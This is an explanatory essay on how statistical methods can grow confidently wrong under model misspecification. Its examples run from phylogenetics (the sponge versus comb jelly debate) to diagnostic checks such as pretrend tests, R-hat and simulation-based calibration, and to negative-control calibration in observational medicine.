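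The difference between the numbers of heads and tails grows only like the square root of the number of tosses, but the odds grow exponentially with that difference. If one of the models were true, the log odds would drift towards it in proportion to the number of tosses, and this drift would soon outweigh the chance fluctuations. With two equally wrong models there is no drift, so chance alone determines which model the odds favor. If one model is slightly less wrong, its probability will eventually approach one, but this can take many tosses. The table assumes that each model starts with a probability of one half. Its last column replaces 60% with 59%, which is slightly closer to the truth than 40%.

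| Tosses | Chance that one of two equally wrong models (40% and 60%) gets over 99% | Chance that the worse of two unequal models (40%, against 59%) gets over 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 23% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 13% |
| 100,000 | 97% | 0.05% |

The risk of being nearly certain of the worse model more than doubles between 100 and 1,000 tosses and later falls. So the method can become overconfident before it becomes reliable, and a researcher with only one dataset cannot tell from the posterior which stage it has reached.

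An equal-weight average of the two models would correctly predict heads half the time. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen, whose work Wu and Martin describe, found that a mixture can also do better than the members of a single model. If a mixture of the members can lie outside the model, it may be closer to the truth than any member is, and the posterior may then fail to concentrate on the closest member. The simplest fix for the coin is to add the fair coin to the list of models, but in real problems someone first has to think of the missing model.

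### Surer of the wrong tree

Biologists face these problems when they work out the order in which species branched off. They line up the same genes from different species and compare them at each position, or site, in the sequence. They then use a model of how sequences change to calculate the probability of the data under each possible tree. The models are always simplifications, and modern datasets are so large that random error is often negligible.

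In 1978 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein showed that parsimony, a popular method for inferring evolutionary trees, could be "positively misleading", meaning that more data would make it more certain to choose the wrong tree. Parsimony picks the tree that needs the fewest changes to explain the sequences. Suppose species A and B are closest relatives, as are C and D, and each site in their sequences has one of two letters. On the fast-evolving branches to A and C, the letter at the end differs from the letter at the start 40% of the time. On the branches to B and D, and on the internal branch that joins the two pairs, it differs 10% of the time.

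A site supports the true tree if A and B share one letter and C and D share the other, which happens at 6.8% of sites. But at 12.4% of sites, A and C share one letter and B and D share the other, because with only two letters available, two fast-changing lineages often arrive at the same one independently. The third pairing, A with D, occurs at 5.2% of sites. Parsimony therefore groups A with C more than eight times in ten with 100 sites, and almost always with 1,000. Biologists often measure their confidence by resampling their sites at random and calculating what share of the new datasets give the same tree. Here that share would approach 100% for the wrong tree. In Felsenstein's setting, with change probabilities p on the two fast branches and q on the other three, parsimony fails whenever p² is greater than q(1 − q). Here p² is 0.16 and q(1 − q) is 0.09.

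This error is called long-branch attraction. Maximum likelihood avoids it if the model of change is right, because the calculation allows for repeated changes on long branches. But *Testing adequacy for DNA substitution models* notes that the error typically returns when the model is too simple and the true tree has long branches separated by a short internal one. Bayesian methods can make the same error. *Long-Branch Attraction Bias and Inconsistency in Bayesian Phylogenetics* reports simulations by Kolaczkowski and Thornton in which the wrong tree's posterior probability tended to be too high when the true tree had long branches in different pairs.

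The best-known case of high confidence in an arbitrary answer also involves trees. If several lineages split at the same moment, the true tree is a star, with no internal branches. A Bayesian analysis that allows only trees in which lineages split two at a time will sometimes give one of those trees a very high probability. *Dissolving the star tree paradox* argues that researchers should give the star some prior probability, which is like adding the fair coin to the list.

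### Sponges or comb jellies

The longest-running dispute of this kind is over which animals branched off first. For over a century most biologists thought it was sponges, because sponges have no nerves or muscles. In 2008 Casey Dunn and colleagues compared genes from 77 organisms and found that it was comb jellies, transparent predators that have both nerves and muscles. Dozens of studies followed, and some reached opposite conclusions from the same data, according to *What were the first animals?*, a Nature feature reprinted in Scientific American.

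The signal is weak because it consists only of changes that happened after the first lineage left and before the next one did, a period that may have lasted less than five million years. Some 600 million years of later change have since overlaid it. As in Felsenstein's example, the result is a very short internal branch between very long ones. If the genes of comb jellies changed quickly, long-branch attraction could pull comb jellies towards the single-celled relatives that biologists use to locate the root, and so make them look like the first animals to branch off. Copley (2025), in *Sponges, ctenophores, and the statistical significance of syntenies*, observes that, very broadly, studies with complex models have tended to favour sponges, and studies with large datasets comb jellies. We would expect this pattern if simple models gave the wrong answer and extra data only increased the apparent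 certainty. But the complex models are also wrong in some way, so the pattern does not settle which animals branched off first.

In November 2025 the case for sponges seemed to become much stronger. In *Integrative phylogenomics positions sponges at the root of the animal tree*, Steenwyk and King (2025) ran 785 tests on new and existing datasets, and all 490 significant results favoured sponges. They counted only the genes that supported the same tree under two different methods. In their main dataset, 82 such genes supported sponges and 6 supported comb jellies.

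Dunn, Zhou and colleagues, in *Response to Integrative phylogenomics positions sponges at the root*, then found that 45 of the 82 genes lacked data from comb jellies, non-animals or both, and so could not bear on the question. One error was a scoring rule that favoured whichever group had more species in the dataset, which had 29 sponges and 13 comb jellies. Another was that the software skipped the step of working out complete trees before comparing them. After Dunn and colleagues corrected both errors, 370 genes supported comb jellies and 174 supported sponges. Steenwyk and King accepted the criticism and asked for a retraction, which *Retraction of Research Article* (Thorp, 2026) announced in Science on 5 February. The agreement of 490 tests had not protected against these errors, because all the tests used the same faulty procedure.

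The corrected count of 370 genes to 174 is more than 8 standard errors from an even split, but that calculation treats the genes as independent. If the comb jelly lineage changed quickly throughout its genome, the same attraction would affect many of its genes in the same direction, and sampling more genes would make the split more significant without removing the bias.

A different kind of evidence is therefore worth more than additional sequences. In *Ancient gene linkages support ctenophores as sister to other animals*, Schultz, Haddock and colleagues (2023) looked at which genes sit together on the same chromosome. These groupings change slowly, and if two chromosomes fuse and their genes become mixed, later rearrangements are very unlikely to sort the genes back into the original groups. Schultz and colleagues compared animals with three of their single-celled relatives. They found seven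 cases in which comb jellies shared an old arrangement with the single-celled species while sponges and the other animals shared a newer one. In four of these, the newer arrangement came from chromosomes that had fused and mixed. They found no case that supported sponges as the sister group instead. These data do not depend on a model of how one letter replaces another in a sequence, so a mistake in such a model cannot explain the result.

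But the result does depend on a different model. To show that the shared groupings were not coincidences, Schultz and colleagues shuffled the genes of every species at random and counted how often groups as large as the real ones appeared. Copley objects that this treats the species as unrelated. Adding an exact copy of a species and shuffling it separately would make every grouping look more significant, although the copy contains no new information. Copley instead tested whether each animal grouping matched the single-celled species better than expected by chance. By this test, three of the five proposed fusions that rest on one single-celled species lose their support, as does one of the four that rest on another. The two fusions supported by both species survive, but the sponge's genes are not thoroughly mixed in either, so the argument from irreversibility is weaker. Copley also points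 out that Schultz and colleagues' analysis of shuffled data sometimes put comb jellies first and never sponges. Shuffled data should favour neither, so some of the signal may come from something other than the arrangement of genes.

Schultz stands by the study. The evidence now leans towards comb jellies, because the strongest recent case for sponges has collapsed and the chromosome data, even on Copley's figures, do not support sponges. Opinions differ widely on how settled the question is. *Toward a genomic understanding of the tree of life*, a 2026 review, describes the debate as no closer to an end than it was at the start, while Quanta Magazine's *Ctenophores Aren’t Just Beautiful. They’re Biological Wonders* (2026) says without qualification that comb jellies split off from the rest of the animals around 700 million years ago. The geneticist Antonis Rokas told Nature that the field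 has relied too heavily on elaborate models and too little on new data, as biologists have sequenced very few species of either group. Sequencing more species could reduce the bias, because a species that splits off partway along a long branch reveals earlier changes that later ones would otherwise hide.

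## Run the checks the data allow, and know what they miss

Plotting the normal model of the clinic's waiting times would have shown that it predicted negative waits. Researchers look for less obvious mistakes with routine checks that need only the data and the model. These checks take little effort and catch many errors. But each one compares some of the data with other data, or with what the model implies, so it misses any error that affects both sides of the comparison equally.

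### Residuals and tests of fit

A residual is the gap between an observed value and the value the model predicts. The analyst plots the residuals against each variable and against the order in which the data came in. A bend means the model has the wrong shape, a funnel means the scatter is uneven, and long runs above or below zero mean neighbouring observations depend on one another. The plot will not show that smoking is missing from the coffee regression, because least squares always leaves the residuals uncorrelated with coffee, whatever produced the slope. The misspecification tests in Mayo and Spanos (2004) likewise check the assumptions needed to model the variables, such as independent trials, but not the gap between those variables and the question of interest.

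A goodness-of-fit test measures the distance between the data and the fitted model as a single number, and rejects the model if chance would rarely produce so large a distance. The result depends heavily on the sample size. Suppose a hospital's planning model treats boys and girls as equally likely, although about 51% of babies are boys. With 100 births, a test at the 5% level rejects the model 5.5% of the time, hardly more often than if it were true. With 9,600 births it rejects the model half the time, and with a million practically always. The model is equally useful to the hospital in all three cases. Lindsay and Liu therefore propose assuming from the start that the model is false and asking how the test's chance of rejecting it grows with the sample size. By that measure the hospital's model is good, because it takes thousands of births to distinguish it from the truth.

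### Simulated data and held-out data

In a posterior predictive check, the analyst fits a Bayesian model, draws a parameter value from the posterior and uses it to simulate a dataset as large as the real one. The analyst repeats the draw and simulation many times, then compares some feature of the real data with the same feature in the simulated datasets. Kelly and colleagues describe such checks as a way to find out whether the model can reproduce the essential features of the data.

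Whether a check finds a problem depends on which feature of the data it compares. Suppose an ambulance station receives an average of 4 calls a day over 200 days, with a variance of 12, and an analyst assumes a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The simulated datasets will also average about 4 calls a day, because the model was fitted to match the mean, so a check on the mean passes. Nearly all their variances will lie between 3 and 5, far below the observed 12, so a check on the variance shows that the model is wrong. No feature of the data would show that the prankster's supply and demand equations are wrong.

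Cross-validation tests a model's predictions on data that were not used to fit it. The analyst splits the data into, say, ten parts, fits the model to nine, predicts the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been predicted once. This detects overfitting, where a model is so flexible that it fits the noise in the data and predicts new cases badly. It does not detect a bias that is also present in the held-out part. In the survey where 70% of 600,000 replies were yes, a held-out tenth would also contain 70% yeses, to within about 0.4 points, even if the whole population were evenly split.

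Choosing the model that predicts best can mean choosing the wrong one. In the example where coffee had no effect on the lungs, adjusting for doctor visits halved the prediction error variance but made coffee falsely appear protective. Frahm (2024) points out in *A Test for the Validity of Regression Models* that a regression model can predict strongly and still be highly invalid as a description, while a valid model may predict weakly.

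### Two routes to the same number

A model is overidentified when its assumptions give more than one way to estimate the same quantity. The requirement that the estimates agree is called an overidentifying restriction. In Koopmans's crop market, rainfall identifies the slope of demand if it affects only sellers. If the price of fertiliser also affects only sellers, it provides a second estimate of the same slope. Suppose the two estimates are −1.5 and −2.5, with independent errors and a standard error of 0.4 each. The J-statistic, which Lars Peter Hansen introduced in 1982, measures how much they disagree. Here it is the squared difference between the estimates divided by the variance of that difference, 1/(0.16 + 0.16) = 3.1. If the assumptions hold, J exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the test does not reject them at the 5% level.

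The J test can detect bias that differs between the estimates. But rainfall and fertiliser prices both change farmers' incomes, and farmers also buy food, so both could shift demand for food. If this biases both estimates by the same amount, they will agree and J will be small.

Andrews and colleagues found 36 papers in the *American Economic Review* from 2020 to 2024 that used the generalised method of moments or something similar. These methods choose a model's parameters so that certain averages implied by the model match those in the data. Of the 36 papers, 22 were over-identified. Only 3 of those 22 reported a J-statistic, but 19 included an informal check, often a plot of the model's averages beside the real ones. Andrews and colleagues suggest that few economists expect their models to hold exactly, and so would take a passed test as a sign of low power.

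An over-identified model usually cannot match every average at once, so the researcher must choose how much weight to give each one. The choice affects only the precision of the estimate if the model is right, but it changes the answer itself if the model is wrong. In the crop market, equal weights give a slope of −2.0 with a standard error of 0.28. Giving the fertiliser estimate three times the weight of the other moves the slope to −2.25 and raises the standard error only to 0.32.

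Andrews and colleagues prove that J measures how far a researcher can move the estimate in this way. The result applies to large samples in which the model's error is about as large as the random error. If the researcher lets the variance rise by a share s above its minimum, the estimate can move up to √s × √J standard errors in either direction from the most precise one. In the crop market the variance rose by a quarter, so the limit is 0.5 × 1.77 × 0.28 = 0.25, which equals the shift above.

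So if √J is above 1.96, a researcher who can choose any weights can reject any hypothesis at the 5% level, including the true one. A model can pass the J-test and still allow this, because the test becomes more lenient as extra restrictions are added. With three of them, a model passes if √J is below 2.8. Andrews and colleagues obtained J-statistics for ten specifications in six of the papers. The test rejected only one at the 5% level, but four had √J above 1.96. Andrews and colleagues therefore want even economists with no interest in the test to report J, as a measure of how much the weights could matter.

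### Splitting the data

An analyst can also estimate the same quantity separately for men and women, for each region, or for the first and second halves of the study. This catches faults that affect only part of the data, such as a badly calibrated instrument at one hospital or a change in the wording of a question. But it misses faults that affect every part equally, like the shrunken ruler.

Even faults that affect only part of the data are hard to detect. If a fault biases one half of the data, the difference between the two halves has twice the bias of the overall estimate but also twice its standard error. A fault that shifts the overall estimate by one standard error therefore also shifts the difference by one standard error, and a test at the 5% level detects it only 17% of the time. If the fault is large enough to be detected half the time, the overall 95% interval already misses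 the true value half the time.

| Check | What the analyst compares | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual plots and tests of fit | Observations with the fitted model | Wrong shape, uneven scatter, dependence between neighbours | A missing cause whose effect the model assigns to a recorded one |
| Posterior predictive check | Real data with simulated data | Features that the model cannot reproduce | Features that nobody compares, or that the fit forces to match |
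| Cross-validation | Predictions with held-out data | Overfitting | Bias in the way all the data came in |
| Overidentifying restrictions | Several estimates of one quantity | Assumptions that fail by different amounts | Faults that move every estimate alike |
| Subgroups and periods | Estimates from parts of the data | Faults confined to one part | Faults common to all parts |

### Why no check can look for everything

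The power of a check is its chance of detecting an error that is there. In *Diagnostics Cannot Have Much Power Against General Alternatives* (2009), the statistician David Freedman argued that model diagnostics have little power unless the analyst can narrowly define what might be wrong. One of his examples is that no test of whether observations are independent can detect every form of dependence.

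For example, suppose an instrument's readings scatter around an unknown mean. A test of independence must keep its false alarm rate at 5% or less whatever the mean is. Now suppose a random calibration error each morning shifts all of that day's readings together. The readings are dependent, but for any given error they look exactly like independent readings around a different mean. So the test raises an alarm at most 5% of the time for each possible error, and therefore at most 5% of the time overall, however many readings we take that day.

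Conditional independence is just as hard to test. Two variables are conditionally independent if they are unrelated among people who match on a third, and the assumption of no hidden confounding has this form. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) proves that if a test keeps its false alarm rate within a set limit for every conditionally independent distribution, it detects any real dependence no more often than that limit. If the third variable is exact income, for example, hardly any two people match, so the test has to compare people with similar incomes, and it cannot rule out that the small remaining differences explain the association. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) states that for every dependent case there is an independent one that the test cannot distinguish from it.

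*Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) considers a weaker requirement, under which the false alarm rate has to hold only in the long run for each distribution separately. Some dependence still goes almost entirely undetected, however large the sample. But Sutherland also constructs a test that eventually detects every dependence above a chosen size.

In *Limits of Econometrics*, Freedman says that researchers should probably use diagnostics more often, because these checks can find a local fault that has a technical fix. But to infer the right model from the data, researchers also need a strong theory that rules out most of the alternatives, and he thought the social sciences rarely have one.

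### Tests of trends before a policy

Ge and Ham's example relies on the assumption that both groups would have changed equally without the policy, which economists call parallel trends. Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without the policy, so they usually test whether the groups were already diverging before it. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) points out that parallel trends before the policy do not guarantee parallel trends afterwards.

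Roth (2022), in *Pretest with Caution*, studied how much bias such tests can miss. He found 70 papers in three leading economics journals with a plot of the gap between two groups over time, and had the data and standard errors he needed for 12 of them. None of the 12 reported how large a drift its data could rule out. For each, he calculated the steady drift that the usual test would detect 80% of the time. The bias from such a drift was often about as large as the effect the paper reported. In the worst case, a drift that the test would detect only half the time produced a bias larger than the reported effect, and the 95% interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time.

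His simplest example has one period before the policy, a base period and one period after. Suppose the policy has no effect, but the treated group drifts upwards by 1.96 standard errors per period. Relative to the base period, the gap between the groups is then 1.96 standard errors too low before the policy and 1.96 too high afterwards. A test on the period before the policy detects the drift half the time. The bias after the policy is the same size, so the researcher also finds a false effect half the time, ten times as often as a 5% test should.

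Passing the test can make the bias worse. The early and later gaps are measured from the same base period, so their random errors are correlated, with a correlation of 0.5 if every period is equally noisy. If the treated group's base figure happens to be low, both gaps move up, which brings the early gap closer to zero and helps the study pass, but takes the later gap further from the truth. Among studies that pass, the average bias is 2.36 standard errors instead of 1.96, and the interval contains the truth 33% of the time instead of 50%. In most of the papers Roth analysed, the bias was larger after passing, and for the effect in the first period after the policy it could more than double.

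Journals that publish only studies that pass may still reduce the average bias, because studies without a drift are more likely to pass. With the numbers above, if half of all studies have the drift, screening lowers the average bias from 0.98 to 0.81 standard errors. If more than about 77% have it, screening raises the average. Roth notes that his sample contains only published papers, which may have weaker tests than others, and that he assumed a steady drift. A drift that speeds up would be harder to detect in time, and one that slows down would be easier to detect.

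Others have tried to repair the test. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021) proposes one that uses only observations without treatment and avoids the selection problem if the errors are independent and have the same variance. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) derives intervals that remain valid after a study passes the test. These intervals depend on an assumption that the data cannot confirm, which is that if the violations before treatment are below a level the researcher sets in advance, those after treatment are no worse.

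### When the chains agree

Simulation diagnostics have a similar weakness, because R̂ compares Markov chains only with one another. Suppose a posterior has two normal peaks, each with a standard deviation of 1. The peak at 0 holds 30% of the probability and the peak at 10 holds 70%, so the true mean is 7. An analyst runs four chains whose steps are too short to cross the gap. If all four start near 0, each has a mean of about 0 and a variance of about 1. R̂ is then about 1, and the analyst reports a mean of 0 with a tiny computing error.

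If instead two chains settle on each peak, the total variance is 26, the variance within each chain is 1, and R̂ is about √26 = 5.1, which is a clear warning. The average over all the chains would still be wrong, at 5, because the number of chains on each peak depends on where they started. Whether the warning appears also depends on the starting points. If each chain has a 10% chance of reaching the higher peak, all four miss it 66% of the time, and twenty chains all miss it 12% of the time.

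*Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic* (2018) reports an experiment of this kind in which five chains met a strict threshold for R̂ after 4,100 steps without finding the second peak. The paper also shows that the traditional threshold of 1.1 is too loose even when the chains miss no peak, since it corresponds to only about five independent draws per chain.

The traditional R̂ can also miss differences in spread. If some chains spread three times as widely as others around the same centre, their means agree and R̂ stays near 1. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* replaces it with a rank-based version that detects such differences. A large R̂ is also ambiguous. *The MCMC convergence graph* (2026) describes a diagnostic that shows whether the chains have split into groups, a few have become isolated, or all of them mix. *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic*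 (Moins, Arbel and colleagues, 2022) calls diagnosing convergence "an essentially unsolved problem".

Comparing the chains with the formula for the target distribution can reveal errors that the chains' output alone does not. *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019) describes a test on a distribution with six peaks. When four chains all sat on one peak, diagnostics based on their output wrongly indicated convergence. A tool that also used the target's formula showed that the chains had missed 88% of the distribution. But the tool requires numerical integration, which is impractical with many parameters.

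### Simulation-based calibration

*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to check a program against known answers. The analyst draws a true parameter value from the prior, simulates a dataset from the model with that value, and runs the program on the dataset to get, say, 99 independent posterior draws. The number of draws below the true value is its rank, which can be anything from 0 to 99. The analyst repeats this 2,000 times and plots how often each rank occurred.

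The true value was drawn from the prior and then used to simulate the data, so, given the data, it is one more draw from the posterior. If the program is correct, the other 99 draws come from the same distribution, and the true value is equally likely to have any rank. Each rank should then occur about 20 times, with most counts varying by chance between 10 and 32.

The shape of the plot helps identify the fault. If the computed posteriors are too narrow, the true value lies outside all the draws too often, and the plot is high at both ends. If they are half as wide as they should be, the lowest rank would occur more than 200 times. Posteriors that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and posteriors that are too low make the plot rise towards the high ranks. The analyst needs many repetitions because even a correct 95% interval misses the true value one time in twenty, while a faulty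 program with very wide intervals hardly ever misses.

This check can detect the failure that R̂ missed. If the simulated datasets produce two-peaked posteriors like the one above, and the chains always settle on the lower peak, the true value will be above all 99 draws about 70% of the time.

Earlier versions of simulation-based calibration would pass a program that ignored the data and returned the prior, because the true value was also drawn from the prior. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, fix this by also ranking quantities that depend on the data, especially the likelihood. They note that a failed check shows a mismatch between the simulator, the program and the algorithm, but not which of them is wrong.

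This method cannot test the model against the world, whichever quantity we choose, because all the data come from the model. A program for the survey that assumed people who didn't reply think like those who did would pass, because that assumption would be true in every simulated survey. Talts et al. and Modrák et al. therefore recommend combining calibration with checks on the real data, such as posterior predictive checks.

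### Simulate the bias you fear

Before trusting a check that passed, an analyst can find out whether it would have failed if a specific error were present. Freedman's argument does not rule this out, because the analyst considers only one error at a time.

1. Name the bias and write it as a process that generates data, such as a treated group that was already drifting upwards.
2. Work out the smallest amount of it that would change the conclusion.
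3. Simulate many datasets with that much bias, each with the size, structure and noise of the real one, and run the check on each exactly as on the real data. Count how often it raises an alarm.
4. Do the same without the bias to find the false alarm rate.
5. Record the final estimate in the simulated datasets that pass, to see whether passing selects for error.

Roth's R package, pretrends, does this for drifts before a policy, including nonlinear ones. Suppose a researcher has one early period and a base period, as in the example above, and estimates that a policy raised test scores by 3 points, with a standard error of 1 for both the early gap and the estimate. A drift of 3 points per period would account for the whole effect, and a drift of just over 1 point would make the corrected interval include zero. The last column is the chance of passing the check with the drift divided by the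 chance of passing without it. This ratio shows how much a pass should change the odds that there is such a drift rather than none.

| Drift per period | Chance of an alarm | Average bias after passing | Passing multiplies the odds of this drift by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0 | – |
| 1 point | 17% | 1.15 points | 0.87 |
| 2 points | 52% | 2.41 points | 0.51 |
| 3 points | 85% | 3.78 points | 0.16 |

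Passing the check is fairly good evidence against a drift large enough to explain the whole effect, but almost no evidence against a 1-point drift. Someone who thought a 1-point drift and no drift were equally likely before the check should still give the 1-point drift a 47% probability afterwards.

The same exercise shows when a check is useless. In the example with normal variables, any test that uses only data on coffee and lung damage would give a factor of 1 for hidden smoking against real harm, whatever the sample size.

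## Test the method where the answer is known

A researcher cannot tell from data on coffee and lung damage alone that smoking explains the association, but can do so with one more variable if they already know how smoking and coffee affect it. Suppose smoking stains people's fingers and coffee does not, and each unit of smoking adds 0.5 units of staining. A regression of staining on coffee then converges to 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, although coffee's true effect on staining is zero. In the other world of that example, where nobody smokes and coffee does harm the lungs, the same regression converges to zero. With 1,000 people the standard error is about 0.035, so the two worlds are easy to tell apart.

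The stains help only because the researcher knows that coffee does not cause them. If coffee did stain fingers, the regression could give 0.15 even if nobody smoked. Any correction for bias needs outside information, such as the known answer here or the official count of doses for the vaccine surveys.

Let b_K be the bias in the known case and b_U the bias in the case of interest. Subtracting b_K from the estimate leaves an error of b_U − b_K. This reduces the error only if b_K lies between zero and twice b_U. In the coffee example, b_U is 0.30 and b_K is 0.15, so the subtraction halves the error. If smoking stained fingers five times as strongly, b_K would be 0.75 and the corrected effect of coffee would be −0.45, a larger error than the original 0.30.

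### Effects that cannot exist

Many studies of medical records found that older people vaccinated against flu were about half as likely to die in winter as those who were not. *Mortality benefits of influenza vaccination in elderly people* points out that flu causes only about 5% of winter deaths, so the reported benefit was ten times what a perfect vaccine could achieve. A researcher told Cornell Alumni Magazine that one could point to twenty papers that reached the same conclusion and were all wrong.

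*Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) tested the method on periods when there was almost no influenza for the vaccine to prevent. The study followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over during an eight-year period. The table gives the risk for vaccinated people divided by the risk for unvaccinated people.

| Period | Death from any cause | Hospital stay for pneumonia |
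|---|---|---|
| Before the flu season | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| During the flu season | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| After the flu season | 0.74 | 0.95 |

The vaccine seemed to work best before there was any flu, probably because healthier people are more willing or able to get vaccinated. Adjusting for the diagnoses in people's medical records did not help, and moved the estimates further from 1 in all three periods.

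Dividing the seasonal figure by the earlier one would not correct this bias, because 0.56/0.39 = 1.44 would mean that the vaccine raised deaths by 44%. The bias evidently fades over time. If it fades steadily, its value during the season should be about halfway between its values before and after the season on a logarithmic scale, which is 0.54. Bias alone would therefore produce roughly the observed 0.56. The vaccine may still save lives, but even a perfect one would lower total winter deaths by only about 5%, and nobody can measure a bias this large precisely enough to detect such a small effect.

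Epidemiologists call such a comparison a negative control, a term that Marc Lipsitch and colleagues popularised in 2010. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) explain that the treatment must not cause the control outcome, and that the control outcome must share the sources of bias of the outcome of interest. Researchers can also use a control exposure, such as a drug that doctors give to similar patients but that does not cause the outcome.

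The data cannot confirm the second condition, that the control shares the bias, and researchers rarely justify it. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers with negative controls, of which only 4.3% explained why the condition should hold. Another 2023 paper, *Negative controls*, warns that a control can show an effect because of a problem that does not affect the main analysis, such as missing data on the control outcome. A control can also show no effect because two biases cancel.

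Some biases do not change the estimate when the true effect is zero, so a negative control cannot detect them. In the salt example, error in the food diaries halved the slope, and half of zero is still zero. A positive control with a known effect of 2 would reveal this bias, because the estimate would be 1. Real positive controls are scarce in medicine because few effects are known precisely and effects often vary between populations. Also, once doctors know that a drug causes bleeding, they stop giving it to patients who are prone to bleed, so the records no longer show the full effect.

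### Fifty controls and a wider interval

One control can show that a study is biased, but the bias in the estimate of interest may be larger or smaller. *Empirical confidence interval calibration for population-level effect estimation studies* (Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses many controls and treats the bias of each as a draw from a common distribution. This procedure, empirical calibration, has five steps.

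1. Choose about 50 outcomes that the treatment does not cause. For two blood thinners, dabigatran and warfarin, one of these was ingrown nails.
2. Run the whole study on each outcome, with the same database, design and adjustments.
3. Make positive controls out of the negative ones. If n patients on the drug had ingrown nails, adding n simulated cases doubles the risk. The simulated cases go mostly to patients whose records make ingrown nails likely, so that the recorded confounders keep their influence.
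4. Separate the bias from the random error. Each estimate, on a logarithmic scale, is the true effect plus a bias plus random error of known size. The biases follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, both of which may change with the size of the true effect.
5. Shift the estimate of interest by μ, and replace its standard error s with √(σ² + s²).

*Empirical calibration of p-values*, a software guide from the Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI) network, applies a simpler version without positive controls to the antidepressant sertraline and bleeding in the gut. The estimated relative risk was 2.08. On the logarithmic scale, this is 0.733 with a standard error of 0.074, almost 10 standard errors from no effect. But drugs that do not cause bleeding had estimates centred on 0.792, a relative risk of 2.2, with a standard deviation of 0.283. Sertraline's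 estimate was therefore typical of drugs that do not cause bleeding, and its calibrated p-value was 0.84.

The same numbers give a calibrated interval. On the log scale, its centre is 0.733 − 0.792 = −0.059 and its standard error is √(0.283² + 0.074²) = 0.293. The calibrated relative risk is 0.94, with an interval from 0.53 to 1.67 instead of 1.80 to 2.40.

The calibrated interval does not shrink to a point as patients accumulate, as an ordinary interval does. With unlimited data s goes to zero, but σ stays at 0.283, so the interval still reaches a factor of 1.74 in each direction. The raw relative risk would have to exceed 3.8 before anyone using this method could conclude that a drug causes bleeding. The calibrated interval for sertraline is compatible with a 50% increase in risk, so the study has not shown the drug to be safe. Bots and colleagues point out that, in general, calibration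 reduces false alarms but misses more real effects.

Schuemie and colleagues tested the full procedure on their replications of four published studies. The table shows the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value, for negative controls and for positive controls with a true relative risk of 4.

| Replicated study | No effect: before | No effect: after | Risk of 4: before | Risk of 4: after |
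|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood thinners, no adjustment | 47% | 98% | 22% | 98% |
| Blood thinners, matched patients | 88% | 94% | 84% | 96% |
| Antidepressants, patients with and without bleeding | 30% | 96% | 6% | 91% |
| Antidepressants, each patient at different times | 60% | 92% | 38% | 94% |

Coverage also stayed close to 95% when they left out each control in turn and calibrated it with the others. Of the two original studies of blood thinners, the unadjusted one implied that dabigatran cut bleeding by about half compared with warfarin, and the matched one found 28% more bleeding. In the replications, calibration made the unadjusted study's interval far wider and hardly changed the matched study's. Readers could not have known from the original intervals alone which design to trust.

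A study can also be badly misleading when its average bias is close to zero. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*, a cohort study from 2026, used 22 negative controls. Their estimates centred on a hazard ratio of 1.02, but bias alone could put a single estimate anywhere between 0.88 and 1.18. Random error was so small that 10 of the 22 controls were statistically significant at a strict threshold of 0.00625. After calibration none of them was, and the apparent link between stress and a skin disease called hidradenitis suppurativa also lost its significance. (The disappearance of the ten false alarms is weak evidence for the method, because the same 22 controls had set the new standard.)

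### When the controls differ from the question

Calibration assumes that the bias in the question of interest comes from the same distribution as the biases in the controls. Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego (2022), in *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, tested calibration on 500 simulated datasets of 50,000 patients each, with a hidden confounder and five negative controls. Without calibration, the 95% intervals contained the true effect 31% of the time. Calibration raised this to 91% when the confounder also affected the controls, with strengths drawn at random, and to 36% when it affected only the outcome of interest.

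In the second case the controls showed almost no bias, so calibration widened the average interval only from 0.10 to 0.13, compared with 0.50 in the first. An analyst would have found both results reassuring.

Calibration can also make intervals worse. In another scenario, the analyst's model left out an interaction between two confounders. The uncalibrated intervals were still sound, with 96% coverage. Calibration with negative and positive controls lowered coverage to 87%, and calibration with negative controls alone lowered it to about 35%.

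Schuemie and colleagues acknowledge that the synthetic positive controls have their own weakness. The simulated cases depend only on what the records contain, so they have no hidden confounding. In *Bayesian Posterior Interval Calibration to Improve the Interpretability of Observational Studies*, Mulgrave and Madigan (2020) built a Bayesian version of the calibration and tested it with and without the synthetic controls. In one large insurance database, the typical gap between actual and stated coverage was 0.61 without calibration, 0.08 with negative controls alone and 0.05 with both kinds, so most of the gain came from the negative controls. Results varied in studies of blood pressure drugs. When the true effect was zero, the uncalibrated intervals did slightly better in four of nine databases.

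Some supposed negative controls are invalid, perhaps because the drug does affect the outcome. *The Fine Art of Tolerance* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fits two normal distributions to the controls, one for the valid ones and one for the rest, and calibrates with the first alone. In simulations where 70% to 90% of the controls were valid, this kept false alarms near 5% in most settings, while the standard method often did not. The estimates alone can't identify which of the two groups is valid, so the method assumes that more than half the controls are. If most of the controls were invalid in the same way, it would discard the valid ones.

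Controls can also help researchers decide which studies to run or report. *Objective study validity diagnostics* (2025) examined 11,716 analyses of negative controls from a large project on blood pressure drugs. The 95% intervals excluded the true value in 15.2% of them. Only 1,633 of the analyses (14%) passed a set of design checks, such as whether enough patients could plausibly have received either drug, but among those the share fell to 3.9%.

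### Observational estimates beside randomised trials

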